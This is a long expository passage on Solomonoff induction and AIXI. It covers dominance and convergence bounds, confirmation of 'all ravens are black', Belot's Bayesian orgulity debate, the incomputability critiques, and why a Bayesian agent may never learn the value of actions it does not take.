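Ergodicity comes closest to what people mean when they call a single history representative, and it can fail even when the source is stationary. Suppose somebody tosses a coin to decide whether to leave the robot in a valley where nine mornings in ten are cloudy or in one where only one in ten is. Before the toss, the probability of cloud on any given morning is one half. But as the robot's record grows, the share of cloudy mornings in it will approach either 90 per cent or 10 per cent, not 50.

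Hutter's results for Bayesian prediction require neither i.i.d. data nor stationarity, and Rathmanner and Hutter add that their result on ravens doesn't need ergodicity either. The universal predictor can handle the two valleys because it only has to forecast the observations it receives. It learns that mornings in its own valley are mostly foggy, and it never has to estimate the average for the other valley. It can also handle a changing climate, but some program must generate the change, because the theorems still assume that the source is computable.

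### A bound that holds for every sequence

One guarantee doesn't even need that assumption, and its proof takes only a few lines. The mixture $\xi$ is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign, and none of the terms is negative. So the sum is at least as large as any single term:

$$\xi(x) \ge w_\nu\, \nu(x)$$

This holds for every sequence $x$ and every hypothesis $\nu$ with prior weight $w_\nu$. The property goes by the name of dominance or domination.

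Now score each predictor by its log loss. If it gave probability $p$ to the percept that arrived, it pays $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A percept predicted with certainty costs nothing, one with probability one half costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits. Since the probabilities of successive percepts multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, the losses add up to $\log_2(1/\xi(x))$ for the mixture and $\log_2(1/\nu(x))$ for the hypothesis. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

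$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{\nu(x)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\nu}$$

If the hypothesis has prior weight $2^{-100}$, the last term is 100, so the mixture's total loss never exceeds the hypothesis's by more than 100 bits, however long the sequence of percepts is.

For example, suppose this hypothesis gives probability 0.9 to what the sky does on each of a million mornings. It loses about 0.152 bits a morning, or 152,003 bits in total. The mixture loses at most 152,103 bits, even though it initially gave the hypothesis almost no weight. If the hypothesis instead predicts every percept correctly and with certainty, the mixture loses at most 100 bits in total. It can then give the correct percept a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, because it loses at least 1 bit each time.

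This argument does not require the hypothesis to be true, and it holds even if an adversary chooses each percept. It also holds if the camera is biased, because the mixture and the hypothesis are tested on the same images.

But the guarantee is relative to the hypotheses, so if every hypothesis with a reasonable weight predicts badly, the mixture may too. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much the mixture can lose at once. It could lose all 100 bits on one morning, if something happens to which it gave a probability of $2^{-100}$.

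### Convergence to the true probabilities

To show that the predictions become accurate, and not merely competitive, one has to assume something about the source. Let $\mu$ be the computable distribution that really generates the stream, and $M$ the universal mixture. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a bound on the total expected squared error, which Rathmanner and Hutter state as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \sum_{x_{1:t}} \mu(x_{<t}) \big( M(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \big)^2 < K(\mu) \ln 2 + O(1)$$

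Here $x_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. The inner sum covers every possible history, weighted by its true probability, and every possible next percept. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source, and $O(1)$ stands for a constant that doesn't depend on the source.

The right-hand side comes from dominance. The source has prior weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the mixture's total extra log loss is at most $K(\mu)$ bits, or $K(\mu) \ln 2$ in natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, the squared error at each step is at most the expected extra log loss at that step.

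For a source with a 100-bit program, the total is about 69 plus the constant. An infinite sum can be this small only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, though there may be exceptional sequences on which they don't. Ignoring the constant, the expected number of steps at which the squared error exceeds 0.01 is at most about 6,900. These steps needn't come at the start, because a source can behave simply for centuries and then change.

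Rathmanner and Hutter discuss this possibility using a second bound, on the errors still to come after $n$ percepts:

$$\sum_{t=n+1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}[h_t \mid x_{1:n}] \le \big( K(\mu \mid x_{1:n}) + K(n) \big) \ln 2 + O(1)$$

where $h_t$ is another measure of the gap between predicted and true probabilities. The important term is $K(\mu \mid x_{1:n})$, the length of the shortest program that specifies the source for someone who already has the history. Their example is a source that shows the same intricate image for ever, where describing the image takes about a million bits. Before the first percept the bound is around 700,000. After a single look it is close to zero, because the rest of the program is just "repeat that".

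This term is small if the future resembles the past, and nearly as large as $K(\mu)$ if the source is about to do something complicated that the history gives no hint of. Rathmanner and Hutter reply to Hume that their bound includes a measure of how far nature departs from uniformity, so they don't have to assume that nature is uniform.

I consider that quantity the closest thing in the theory to a measure of how representative a history is, but the robot can't use it.

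The term depends on $\mu$, which the robot doesn't know. Two sources can produce the same first thousand mornings, after which one carries on as before and the other switches to an elaborate new pattern. The term is small for the first source and large for the second, although the robot's history is the same. Someone who knew the source could work out how informative the history was, but the robot can't, because it is still trying to learn the source.

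### What "a reasonable sampling process" has to mean

Universal generalisations are hard for many theories of induction. Rathmanner and Hutter consider an agent that has seen 1,000 of a million ravens, all black. Under Laplace's even prior over proportions, the next raven is very probably black, but the probability that all ravens are black is only 0.1 per cent. With infinitely many ravens, that probability is zero however many the agent sees. Putting half the prior weight on the proportion being exactly 1 raises it to 101/102 after 100 black ravens, but it is hard to justify treating that proportion specially. The universal prior gives some weight to every computable proportion, and more to simple ones such as 0 and 1.

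For the full problem, they allow four kinds of percept: a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven, and a non-black non-raven. They then state "all ravens are black" in two ways. The physical version is that the share of non-black ravens in the population is zero. The observational version is that no non-black raven ever appears in the stream of percepts.

If each percept is an independent random draw from the population, the two versions are either both true or both false, because any white ravens in the population would eventually appear. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the agent's confidence in both then tends to 1. They then drop the i.i.d. assumption using a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which extends convergence from the next percept to claims about the whole infinite future, such as "no white raven will ever appear". They conclude that the universal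 mixture strongly confirms the raven hypothesis "under any reasonable sampling process", provided no non-black raven appears.

However, this second proof covers only the observational version. It requires only that the process be computable and have probability zero of ever producing a non-black raven. A camera that always points away from the white ravens meets both conditions. The robot correctly becomes practically certain that its images will never show a white raven, even if many live on the far side of the mountain.

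A conclusion about birds follows only if "reasonable" also means that the process would eventually show a white raven if there were any, which the proof does not require. Williams's critics were asking for much the same assurance. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that the observational version may be more appropriate philosophically, because it concerns only what an agent can observe. That position is defensible, but few people who say that all ravens are black mean a claim about their own future observations.

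### When a black raven counts against the rule

Confidence in the observational version also grows very slowly. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* that the remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable rate of decline to zero. This is because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. A program that shows only black ravens until percept number $10^{10^{100}}$ and then a white one is barely longer than a program that shows black ravens for ever, and no history of feasible length can rule out the program with the white raven. Predictions about the next raven improve much faster, because they don't depend on what happens that far ahead.

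Seeing a black raven can even lower the agent's confidence that all ravens are black. This violates the philosopher Jean Nicod's principle that seeing an F that is G supports "all Fs are G". The principle also leads to Carl Hempel's well-known paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so Nicod's principle implies that seeing a green apple supports it.

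Leike and Hutter give up the principle, partly because of an example from I. J. Good. One possible world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random turns out to be a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so an agent that considered the two worlds equally probable should lower its confidence that all ravens are black from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

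They also imagine a friend who collects atypical objects. For someone who knows nothing else about ravens, a black one in her collection is no reason to think that ravens are generally black. The universal mixture can deal with this biased sampling because some of its programs include the friend and her tastes. Those programs gain weight if her habits show up in the stream of observations, for example if her collection also contains a two-headed coin and a square egg. An agent using the mixture can therefore learn about a sampling bias, but only if the bias changes what the agent sees.

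### Two programs with the same output

Two different programs might have produced the robot's images. The first simulates a country where all ravens are black and outputs the images the bolted camera would record there. The second simulates a country with white ravens behind the mountain, where the camera never points, and outputs identical images. In this example, the first program is 5,000 bits long and the second is 5,030.

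Both predict every image perfectly, so, as with Meadow and Salt, their odds stay at the prior value forever, here $2^{30}$ to 1, or about a billion to one. Rathmanner and Hutter defend such preferences as common sense. When a watch shows one o'clock, it might really be three and the watch two hours slow, but nobody takes that seriously without a reason. Someone with a watch can compare it with other clocks, though, while the robot has nothing to check its 30-bit preference against.

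The universal prior's bias toward short programs needn't favour black ravens either, because a short program may well imply that unseen places differ from seen ones. Suppose the images include crows, and the shortest way to reproduce the images involves a law that makes birds paler at high altitude. Exempting ravens from that law would take extra bits, so the program with white ravens on the mountain could be the shorter one.

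Program length also depends on the machine that runs the programs. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complicated, one can design a universal machine on which it counts as simple. They ask for a "natural" machine without such biases but admit that nobody has rigorously defined one. Their main reply is that the choice of machine matters only for short histories, since enough data will outweigh it. This works when programs make different predictions. Because our two programs always make the same predictions, another machine could reverse the 30-bit advantage and no number of images would correct it.

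If a hypothesis is a probability distribution over streams, the two programs express the same hypothesis rather than rival ones, because they output the same stream. A third program that output the images without simulating a country would also express that hypothesis. The theory gives a probability for the next image, but it can give one for white ravens behind the mountain only if somebody adds a way to interpret each program's internal workings.

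If the camera might move, the two programs are separate hypotheses. Suppose a landslide turns it towards the mountain on the 5,000th morning. The programs then predict different images. If the white ravens are there, and these two programs are the only serious candidates, the robot loses about 30 bits that morning and predicts well afterwards. That loss is small over a lifetime of forecasting, but it may not be small for an agent whose survival depends on that morning's prediction.

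### Whether this solves the problem of induction

Hutter has made strong claims for the theory, though he has usually qualified them. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he wrote that the theory "presumably solves the induction problem", but allowed that further discussion might reveal a flaw. In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), he called the arguments forceful but said they needed more elaboration to convince the scientific world that the problem is "essentially solved". In 2011, Rathmanner and Hutter wrote that Solomonoff had solved the problem of inductive reasoning in the same or a similar sense as classical logic solves the problem of deductive reasoning.

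Like logic, universal induction doesn't supply true premises. Leike and Hutter say that one can justify the theory purely deductively. If so, it avoids the circular half of Hume's dilemma, since its theorems don't rely on induction having worked before. They avoid the other half by proving only a conditional claim, not that nature will continue as it has. If the source is computable, the predictor's total error is finite, and the limit on that error is low if the source is simple.

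Rathmanner and Hutter are less careful when they defend the preference for simplicity. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible set of data. They call the assumption behind this average absurd, because the world is clearly full of structure and denying this contradicts our experience. That may be true, but it is an argument from experience, and Hume asked what entitles anyone to rely on experience. In the same passage, they criticise another principle of learning for the same circularity.

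A critic can accept all the theorems and still object that the theory answers a different question. The problems of Hume's loaf, Williams's barrel and the ravens concern unobserved things in the world, whereas the universal mixture predicts only percepts. It needs no sampling assumption because it makes no claim about anything that a sample could misrepresent.

Rathmanner and Hutter answer that science is a tool for making predictions that help agents get what they want, so a difference that never shows up in any percept doesn't matter. This is correct for Hutter's agent, because its rewards are part of its percepts and unseen ravens can't affect them. It is less convincing for people, who care about things they will never observe. They make wills, for example, and protect animals they will never see.

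Both sides seem right about different questions. The theory of universal induction shows that a forecaster that can't affect what it receives doesn't need an unbiased sample to predict its stream of observations. But the theory doesn't show that the sample is unbiased, so anyone who wants to know about an unobserved part of the environment, such as the far side of a mountain filmed by a camera, still needs some reason to think that the camera would have shown it.

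Hutter also limited his claim to prediction. For AIXI, which acts, he wrote in 2009 that "victory cannot be claimed yet", because the convergence results are much weaker. A robot fixed in place only has to forecast the images it will receive. If it can drive, it has to compare the images it would receive on each possible route, although it will take only one.

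## Why a Bayesian learner expects in advance to succeed

Solomonoff's convergence theorem holds only with probability 1, so a robot relying on it has reason to check whether its own sequence of observations is one of the exceptions. For now the robot is bolted to its rock, so it only makes predictions and does not act.

### Whose probability it is

The theorem uses the source's probability distribution. Under that distribution, the exceptions together have probability zero, but this doesn't make them impossible. For example, every infinite sequence of fair coin flips has probability zero, including the one that comes up.

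*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) quotes a bound, from earlier work by Hutter and Andrej Muchnik, that shows how the source's luck enters. With probability at least $1-\delta$ according to the source $\mu$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} h_t \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu} + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $h_t$ is a measure of the gap between predicted and true probabilities at step $t$, and $w_\mu$ is the source's prior weight. If the weight is $2^{-100}$ and $\delta$ is one in a million, the right-hand side is about 97. So the source has at most one chance in a million of producing a stream on which the total error exceeds 97. But the robot doesn't know the source, so it can't tell which streams are the unlucky ones.

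It can work out its own probability of success, by averaging over the hypotheses on its list. Each hypothesis gives probability 1 to the streams on which the mixture converges to that hypothesis's predictions. If the weights add up to 1, the average is

$$\sum_i w(i) \times 1 = 1$$

The robot is therefore certain of success before its first image arrives. Simon Huttegger explains in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) that a theorem by Joseph Doob extends this from predictions to claims about the whole infinite stream. For any such claim, the agent gives prior probability 1 to its credence approaching 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Several philosophers have pointed out that the theorem establishes only what the agent expects, not that the agent will reach the truth.

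The example of the two valleys shows the difference. One has cloud on nine mornings in ten and the other on one in ten. Suppose the robot considers only these two hypotheses, treats mornings as independent under both, and starts with 50 per cent credence in each. One cloudy morning raises its credence in the cloudy valley to 90 per cent, and one clear morning lowers it to 10 per cent. If the robot is in the cloudy valley, its credence in that valley will average 82 per cent after one morning and, with probability 1, approach 100 per cent in the long run. The same holds for the clear valley, so the robot is certain that it will find out where it is.

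Now suppose that cloudy and clear mornings alternate. The first cloudy morning raises the robot's credence to 90 per cent, the next clear one returns it to 50, and this repeats forever. Both hypotheses are false, and the robot never settles on either. Yet after a million mornings it is still certain that it will eventually identify the right valley, because both hypotheses give probability zero to its credence swinging like this forever, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

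The robot's forecasts have an average log loss of about 1.74 bits a morning, while 50-50 forecasts would have a loss of 1 bit. A meteorologist who saw that record would drop both hypotheses, but the robot can't, because Bayesian updating only redistributes probability among the hypotheses it started with.

The universal mixture's list includes alternating mornings, so it would succeed on this stream. But its certainty of success comes from the same averaging, which gives probability 1 for any list of this kind, whether or not the true source is on it. An agent with typical data and an agent with very misleading data are equally sure of success, so neither can use that confidence to test its data.

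The robot is certain of success only on questions that the complete stream of images would settle. Gordon Belot gives an example of this limit in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013). Someone hears the results of endless tosses of a coin and has to work out both its bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. A Bayesian expects to learn the bias but not the denomination, because no sequence of heads and tails is evidence about the denomination. Similarly, the robot can stay unsure about Meadow and Salt indefinitely.

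### Belot's argument

Belot thinks that even this much certainty is a defect in the Bayesian account of rationality. He uses topology rather than probability to measure the size of the set of sequences on which a learner fails.

An infinite sequence of 1s and 0s can record the weather each morning, with 1 for cloudy and 0 for clear. A set of such sequences is *nowhere dense* if every finite beginning has a finite extension that no sequence in the set starts with. A *meagre* set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and its complement is *residual*. Belot calls a property typical if the sequences that have it form a residual set. This differs from being typical of a source, which depends on the source's probabilities.

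For example, the set of all sequences with no cloud after morning 100 is nowhere dense. Given any beginning, one can add clear mornings until the hundredth has passed and then add a cloudy one, and no sequence in the set starts like that. The same is true for morning 101, morning 102 and so on. Together these sets form a larger set, Stop, which contains every sequence in which the cloud eventually stops for good. Stop is meagre, so in Belot's sense it is typical for cloud to keep coming back.

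Meagre sets can be understood through a game in which two players take turns adding a block of mornings to a growing sequence. The first player wins if the infinite result belongs to Stop. The second player can always win by adding one cloudy morning each turn. In general, a set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always keeps the result out of it. According to Belot, Stefan Banach proved one case of this.

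Although Stop is meagre, no finite record can rule it out, since any beginning might continue with clear mornings for ever, and no finite record can confirm it. Belot considers agents who have to judge questions like this and whose priors are *open-minded*, meaning that whatever they have seen, some further data would take their credence in Stop to at least one half and other data would take it below one half.

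One such prior assigns half its weight to a fair coin and divides the other half among a numbered list of Stop's members, with nine tenths of that half on the first, nine hundredths on the second, and so on. Suppose the first member is "clear every morning", so its starting weight is 0.45. Ten clear mornings reduce the coin's weight from 0.5 to about 0.0005 and leave the 0.45 unchanged, so the agent becomes more than 99.8 per cent confident of Stop.

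Whoever chooses the weather can reverse this by repeatedly showing the agent weather that contradicts the heaviest surviving member of Stop. Each of these mornings cuts Stop's total weight to a tenth or less but only halves the coin's weight, so the credence soon drops below one half. A long enough run of clear mornings then raises it again. Whoever chooses the weather can alternate between the two forever, so that the agent never settles on an answer.

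Sequences of this kind are topologically typical. For any number $k$, any finite beginning can be extended to make the agent change its mind at least $k$ times, and later data cannot undo those changes. The sequences that produce fewer than $k$ changes therefore form a nowhere dense set. The union of these sets over all $k$ is meagre, and every sequence outside it makes the agent change its mind infinitely often. By Doob's theorem, the agent gives the set of those remaining sequences probability zero.

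Somebody might adopt a prior as the best available and still think there is some chance that it will fail. That attitude seems sensible, but Belot complains that Bayesian theory rules it out as incoherent. He doesn't blame Bayesians for failing, since any other open-minded method also fails on typical sequences.

### Which premise the replies deny

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, deny that topological size is a guide to reasonable belief. The sequences in which the share of heads approaches one half form a meagre (topologically small) set, although they have probability 1 for a fair coin. In a topologically typical sequence, the share of heads swings forever between values near 0 and near 1. It would be immodest to give every meagre set probability zero, because one would then be certain of these swings before the first toss and remain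 certain whatever happened.

They seem right about topology. But the robot with two valleys on its list was certain it would succeed, even though it failed every morning. That example requires only one sequence and no notion of size.

Their own standard of modesty is whether shared evidence would bring people with different opinions into agreement. This standard works better in the case of the alternating mornings. A second robot that started at 90 per cent for the cloudy valley would swing between 90 and about 99 per cent while the first swung between 50 and 90, and an observer could take their permanent disagreement as a warning. The observer would get no such warning from two robots with the same prior, because they would agree at every step.

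According to *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2019), Cisewski and colleagues attack a stronger premise than Belot needs. He has to show only that a rational person sometimes may give typical failures some probability, not that everyone must. Nielsen and Stewart compare this to Bruno de Finetti's lottery, which has one ticket for every whole number. The usual rule of countable additivity requires the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive outcomes to add up to the probability that one of them happens. Under this rule the lottery can't be fair, because the total is infinite if every ticket has the same positive probability and zero if every ticket has probability zero. De Finetti thought it reasonable to regard the lottery as fair, so he rejected the rule and required additivity only for finite lists.

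In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) answers Belot in the same way. The convergence theorem needs countable additivity, so a Bayesian who doesn't accept countable additivity as a requirement of rationality can doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. Elga's example is a coin that behaves in every finite run as if the chance of heads were one in ten, but lands heads nine times in ten in the infinite long run, or the other way round.

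Cisewski and colleagues reply that an agent who believed this would interpret the evidence in reverse and still be certain of getting the answer right. They offer a variant that does produce doubt. If the coin looks fair in every finite run, whatever its long-run share, the agent's credence stays at one half for ever. But they don't consider such beliefs reasonable, since the agent is sure that the relevant evidence always lies in the future. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) goes further and calls beliefs of this general kind deceptive rather than modest.

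Nielsen and Stewart prove that the escape is widely available. For any prior, one can keep its probabilities for every finite stretch of data and choose the probabilities of infinite claims so that every typical set of failures has a positive probability. This answers Belot on his own terms. But the old and new priors agree about every finite stretch, so a robot that switched would make the same forecasts every morning and change only by acquiring a doubt about the infinite future.

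Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, rejects the topological premise too, but he mainly objects to treating infinite sequences as things one could learn. If a prior excludes no finite beginning, every beginning of a sequence on which the agent fails is also the beginning of one on which it succeeds. He therefore adopts a framework from Andrei Kolmogorov that treats two claims as the same when the prior gives probability zero to their differing in truth value. In this framework, the set of failures is the same as the empty set.

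Huttegger argues that this does not hide the failures, since no finite observation could identify them. His defense works for Stop but less well for the alternating mornings. The prior gives that failure probability zero too, so the framework excludes it, although anyone can see from a few hundred forecasts that something is wrong. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, he instead uses infinitely small and infinitely large numbers. Convergence can then fail with positive probability on questions beyond the reach of finite evidence, which allows some modesty within Bayesian theory.

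In *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, Weatherson (2015) denies that a rational agent needs a precise probability for every proposition. He accepts Belot's argument against agents with precise probabilities and regards it as a reason to use imprecise ones.

### Building a sequence that defeats a predictor

Belot gives another example that doesn't depend on open-minded priors. A forecaster announces the chance of snow each day, and it snows exactly when the announced chance is below one half. The forecasts never match the frequencies, yet a Bayesian forecaster assigns probability zero to such a permanent mismatch.

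Putnam used the same device in 1963 to argue against a computable universal predictor, directing his argument at Carnap's inductive logic. Laplace's rule, for example, gives cloud a probability of $(c+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ mornings, of which $c$ were cloudy. The rule fails if each next morning is cloudy when this probability is one half or less, and clear otherwise.

| Morning | Predicted chance of cloud | Weather chosen | Chance the rule gave to that weather |
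|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | cloudy | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | clear | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | cloudy | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | clear | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | cloudy | 1/2 |
| 6 | 4/7 | clear | 3/7 |

The result is again the alternating sequence. Laplace's rule never assigns the actual weather a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit every morning, while a program that predicts alternation loses nothing.

If the rule is improved to detect alternation, the same procedure produces a new sequence that defeats the improved rule, and so on for every later improvement. The program that generates such a sequence needn't be much longer than the predictor's own, so the simplest sequence that defeats a robot is at most slightly more complicated than the robot's software.

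### What the universality amounts to

This construction doesn't apply to the universal mixture, because no program can compute the mixture. Sterkenburg asks how much its universality is worth in that case. One possible answer follows Hans Reichenbach, who defended induction by arguing that although nobody can promise a method will succeed, perhaps some method succeeds whenever any method can. The mixture seems to be such a method, since the bound on its log loss means it never does much worse than any computable predictor. But if only computable methods count as possible, the mixture isn't a possible method.

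Leonid Levin, who put Solomonoff's theory on a rigorous footing around 1970, enlarged the list of hypotheses in a way that seems to help. He admitted programs that may stall and never produce another percept. The probabilities they give to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, and such an assignment is called a *semi-measure*. There may be no program that computes a semi-measure of Levin's kind exactly, but some program can approach each of its values from below. A mixture of all the hypotheses on the enlarged list is now itself on the list.

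However, a prediction is the ratio of two such values, and lower bounds on both don't give a lower bound on the ratio. Sterkenburg shows with a second construction that the predictions can't be approached from below. If a program could do this, we could use it to build a sequence of cloudy and clear mornings. The sequence starts with cloudy mornings and continues until the program establishes that the predictor gives another one more than an even chance. This must happen eventually, because "always cloudy" is a computable sequence. The next morning is clear, and then the process repeats. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor is wrong about it infinitely often, which contradicts its universality.

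A program can at best produce guesses that eventually converge on the right prediction, and it can't tell how close they are. Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline has to stop the program at some point, and if they use a computable rule to decide when, the forecasts are no longer universal. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal method of prediction exists, and that the Solomonoff-Levin predictors are optimal only among predictors that come from Levin's semi-measures, which is hardly a natural description of the methods available to anyone.

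He also doubts that the preference for short programs explains what the predictors can do. The proof of their reliability uses only dominance, which other ways of assigning the weights would also provide.

The mixture converges for every computable source, and one could value it for that alone, without asking for a usable method. The computability of the source is then an assumption about nature. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, nature isn't under the same computability restrictions as statisticians. To hold that this assumption rules nothing out, one has to believe that computable processes generate every sequence we could ever meet, and Sterkenburg finds that claim hard to evaluate. The robot's data can't refute it, because any finite history is the output of some program.

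### How far two universal machines can disagree

Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the prior weights, which affect predictions. Defenders of the theory often cite the invariance theorem, under which the lengths of the shortest programs for any sequence on two given universal machines differ by at most a constant, because each machine can imitate the other. If the constant is 100 bits, the difference is at most 0.1 bits per percept over a thousand percepts and 0.0001 over a million.

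Sterkenburg points out that this guarantees little. It requires fixing the two machines before considering the sequence. If someone picks the machines after seeing the history, they can make the difference as large as they like. Even with both machines fixed, the predictors can differ little on average over a million mornings and still make opposite forecasts for the next one. For any two Solomonoff-Levin predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

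If the source is computable, both predictors converge with probability 1 to its probabilities, and so to each other. But the exact predictors can't be computed, and two computable approximations needn't converge to the same predictions, even for a computable source. Sterkenburg credits Sven Neth with the resulting dilemma for the theory's defenders. They can answer the complaint about incomputability by pointing to approximations, or the complaint about the choice of machine by pointing to convergence, but not both. The advice to approximate the ideal also gives almost no guidance, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it on some universal machine.

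### Convergence on individual random sequences

Convergence with probability 1 doesn't tell us which sequences are the exceptions. One might hope that they are all freakish, like endless heads from a fair coin. Per Martin-Löf defined precisely when a sequence isn't freakish. A sequence fails a test if an algorithm can list, for each $n$, a set of beginnings that has total probability at most $2^{-n}$ and includes a beginning of that sequence. Endless heads fails for a fair coin because the algorithm can list "$n$ heads in a row". A sequence that passes every such test is random for that source, and the random sequences together have probability 1.

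In *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (2004), Hutter and Muchnik showed that for some universal machines, there is a computable source and a sequence random for it on which the Solomonoff-Levin predictions don't converge to the true probabilities. Tor Lattimore and Hutter extended this result in 2013 to every universal mixture of Levin's kind. Neither result contradicts Solomonoff's theorem, because the exceptions have probability zero.

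Hutter and Muchnik also found a predictor that does converge on every random sequence of every computable source. It mixes only computable probability distributions, leaving out Levin's stalling programs. Sterkenburg prefers this mixture because its assumption about the source is more natural. The mixture is also incomputable. It wouldn't help a robot check its own stream, because when the source is a fair coin, every finite history begins some sequences that are random and others that aren't.

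## What an agent learns about actions it does not take

So far the robot has had no influence on what it sees. Once someone unbolts it from the rock, its expectations affect where it drives, and its route determines which of those expectations it can check. Part of the convergence theory still holds, because an agent like AIXI still learns the results of the actions it takes. But it may never learn what other actions would have led to, even with unlimited time and computing power.

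### What carries over from prediction

Comparing policies requires a number for how good each one is. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the reward the agent can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. In the simplest scheme, a reward loses a fixed fraction of its weight with each cycle of delay. If a reward one cycle away counts $\gamma$ times as much as one now, the value after a history $h$ is

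$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = (1-\gamma)\; \mathbf{E}\big[\, r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots \mid h \,\big]$$

The expectation is over the percepts that $\nu$ would give if $\pi$ chose every action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the factor $1-\gamma$ puts the value on the same scale, so an agent that receives a reward of 0.6 in every cycle has a value of 0.6.

Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $\xi$ the agent's mixture, which gives $\mu$ a positive prior weight. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that if the agent follows $\pi$, then with probability 1

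$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) \to 0$$

The agent's estimate of its policy's value approaches the true value, a result called on-policy value convergence. The theorem applies to every policy, including very bad ones. Hutter had proved a weaker form in 2005, in which the error shrinks on average.

The proof reduces acting to prediction by fixing the policy. The policy then determines every action, so the agent and its environment together produce a single stream of percepts. The mixture dominates the true distribution over that stream, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem its probabilities for the entire remaining stream approach the true ones. The policy's value is an average of rewards over that stream, so the mixture's estimate of it also converges to the true value.

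The argument doesn't work for a policy the agent isn't following. That policy would have produced a different stream, which the agent has seen only up to the first point where the two policies choose different actions. A robot that always waits by the river will learn what waiting is worth, but its estimate for crossing the ridge can stay wrong forever. As Leike points out, the theorem therefore doesn't imply that the agent's policy approaches the best one. If the agent underestimates a better policy, it may not follow that policy, and then it never receives the percepts that would correct the estimate.

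An agent can learn about a policy it does not follow (off-policy learning) when its data cover that policy's actions. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of one policy while following another, but Leike notes that algorithms of this family typically rely on visiting every state many times. An agent can also learn about an untried action indirectly, if its hypotheses connect that action to something it does observe. For example, if the same rain falls on both sides of the ridge under every serious hypothesis, a wet year in the valley is evidence about the far side. But that connection comes from the prior, and the agent cannot test it by observing only the valley.

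### Two actions, one of them never tried

A perfectly rational agent can end up in this position, as in the following example. Action A always gives a reward of 0.6. Action B either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent assigns a prior probability of $p$ to its always giving 1. One trial of B would show which reward it gives.

If B turns out to be worthless, the trial costs the agent 0.6, the reward it would have got from A in that cycle. If B is good, the agent gains 0.4 in that cycle and in every later one, which adds up to $0.4/(1-\gamma)$ after discounting. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if

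$$p \times \frac{0.4}{1-\gamma} > (1-p) \times 0.6, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{0.6\,(1-\gamma)}{1-0.6\,\gamma}$$

The threshold falls from about 0.13 with a discount factor of 0.9 to about 0.015 with a discount factor of 0.99, because a more patient agent gives more weight to the later years in which it could benefit if B is good.

Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and a $p$ of 0.10. Sticking with A has a value of 0.6. Trying B once and then choosing the better action has a value of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.6$, or 0.586, so the agent chooses A and receives 0.6. That reward had probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1 and $p$ stays at 0.10. The agent therefore faces the same decision in every later cycle and always chooses A. It never makes a mistake in updating or planning, and its estimate of its own policy's value is correct from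 the start.

If 10 per cent of Bs are good, then about 100 of a thousand such agents forgo a better action for the rest of their lives. Together they lose 400 units of discounted reward, 4 each. The other 900 save 540 units, 0.6 each, by skipping a useless trial, so staying with A is right for the group. If half of the Bs were good, the same policy would lose 2,000 units and save only 300, but every agent would still see only rewards of 0.6. The case for staying with A depends on the 10 per cent figure, and an agent that stays with A never gets evidence about it. Game theorists call the same situation among several players a self-confirming equilibrium.

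### Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring

Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI does not always find a reason to look again, even though its list of hypotheses includes every computable environment. He extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed prior, so the problem in the example is not simply due to its short list of hypotheses or the agent's impatience. Leike sets out a version from Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

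AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment on its list, the value of its policy approaches the best value still achievable from where it is. It can make early mistakes and still meet this standard, as long as it eventually acts about as well as an agent in the same position that knew the environment.

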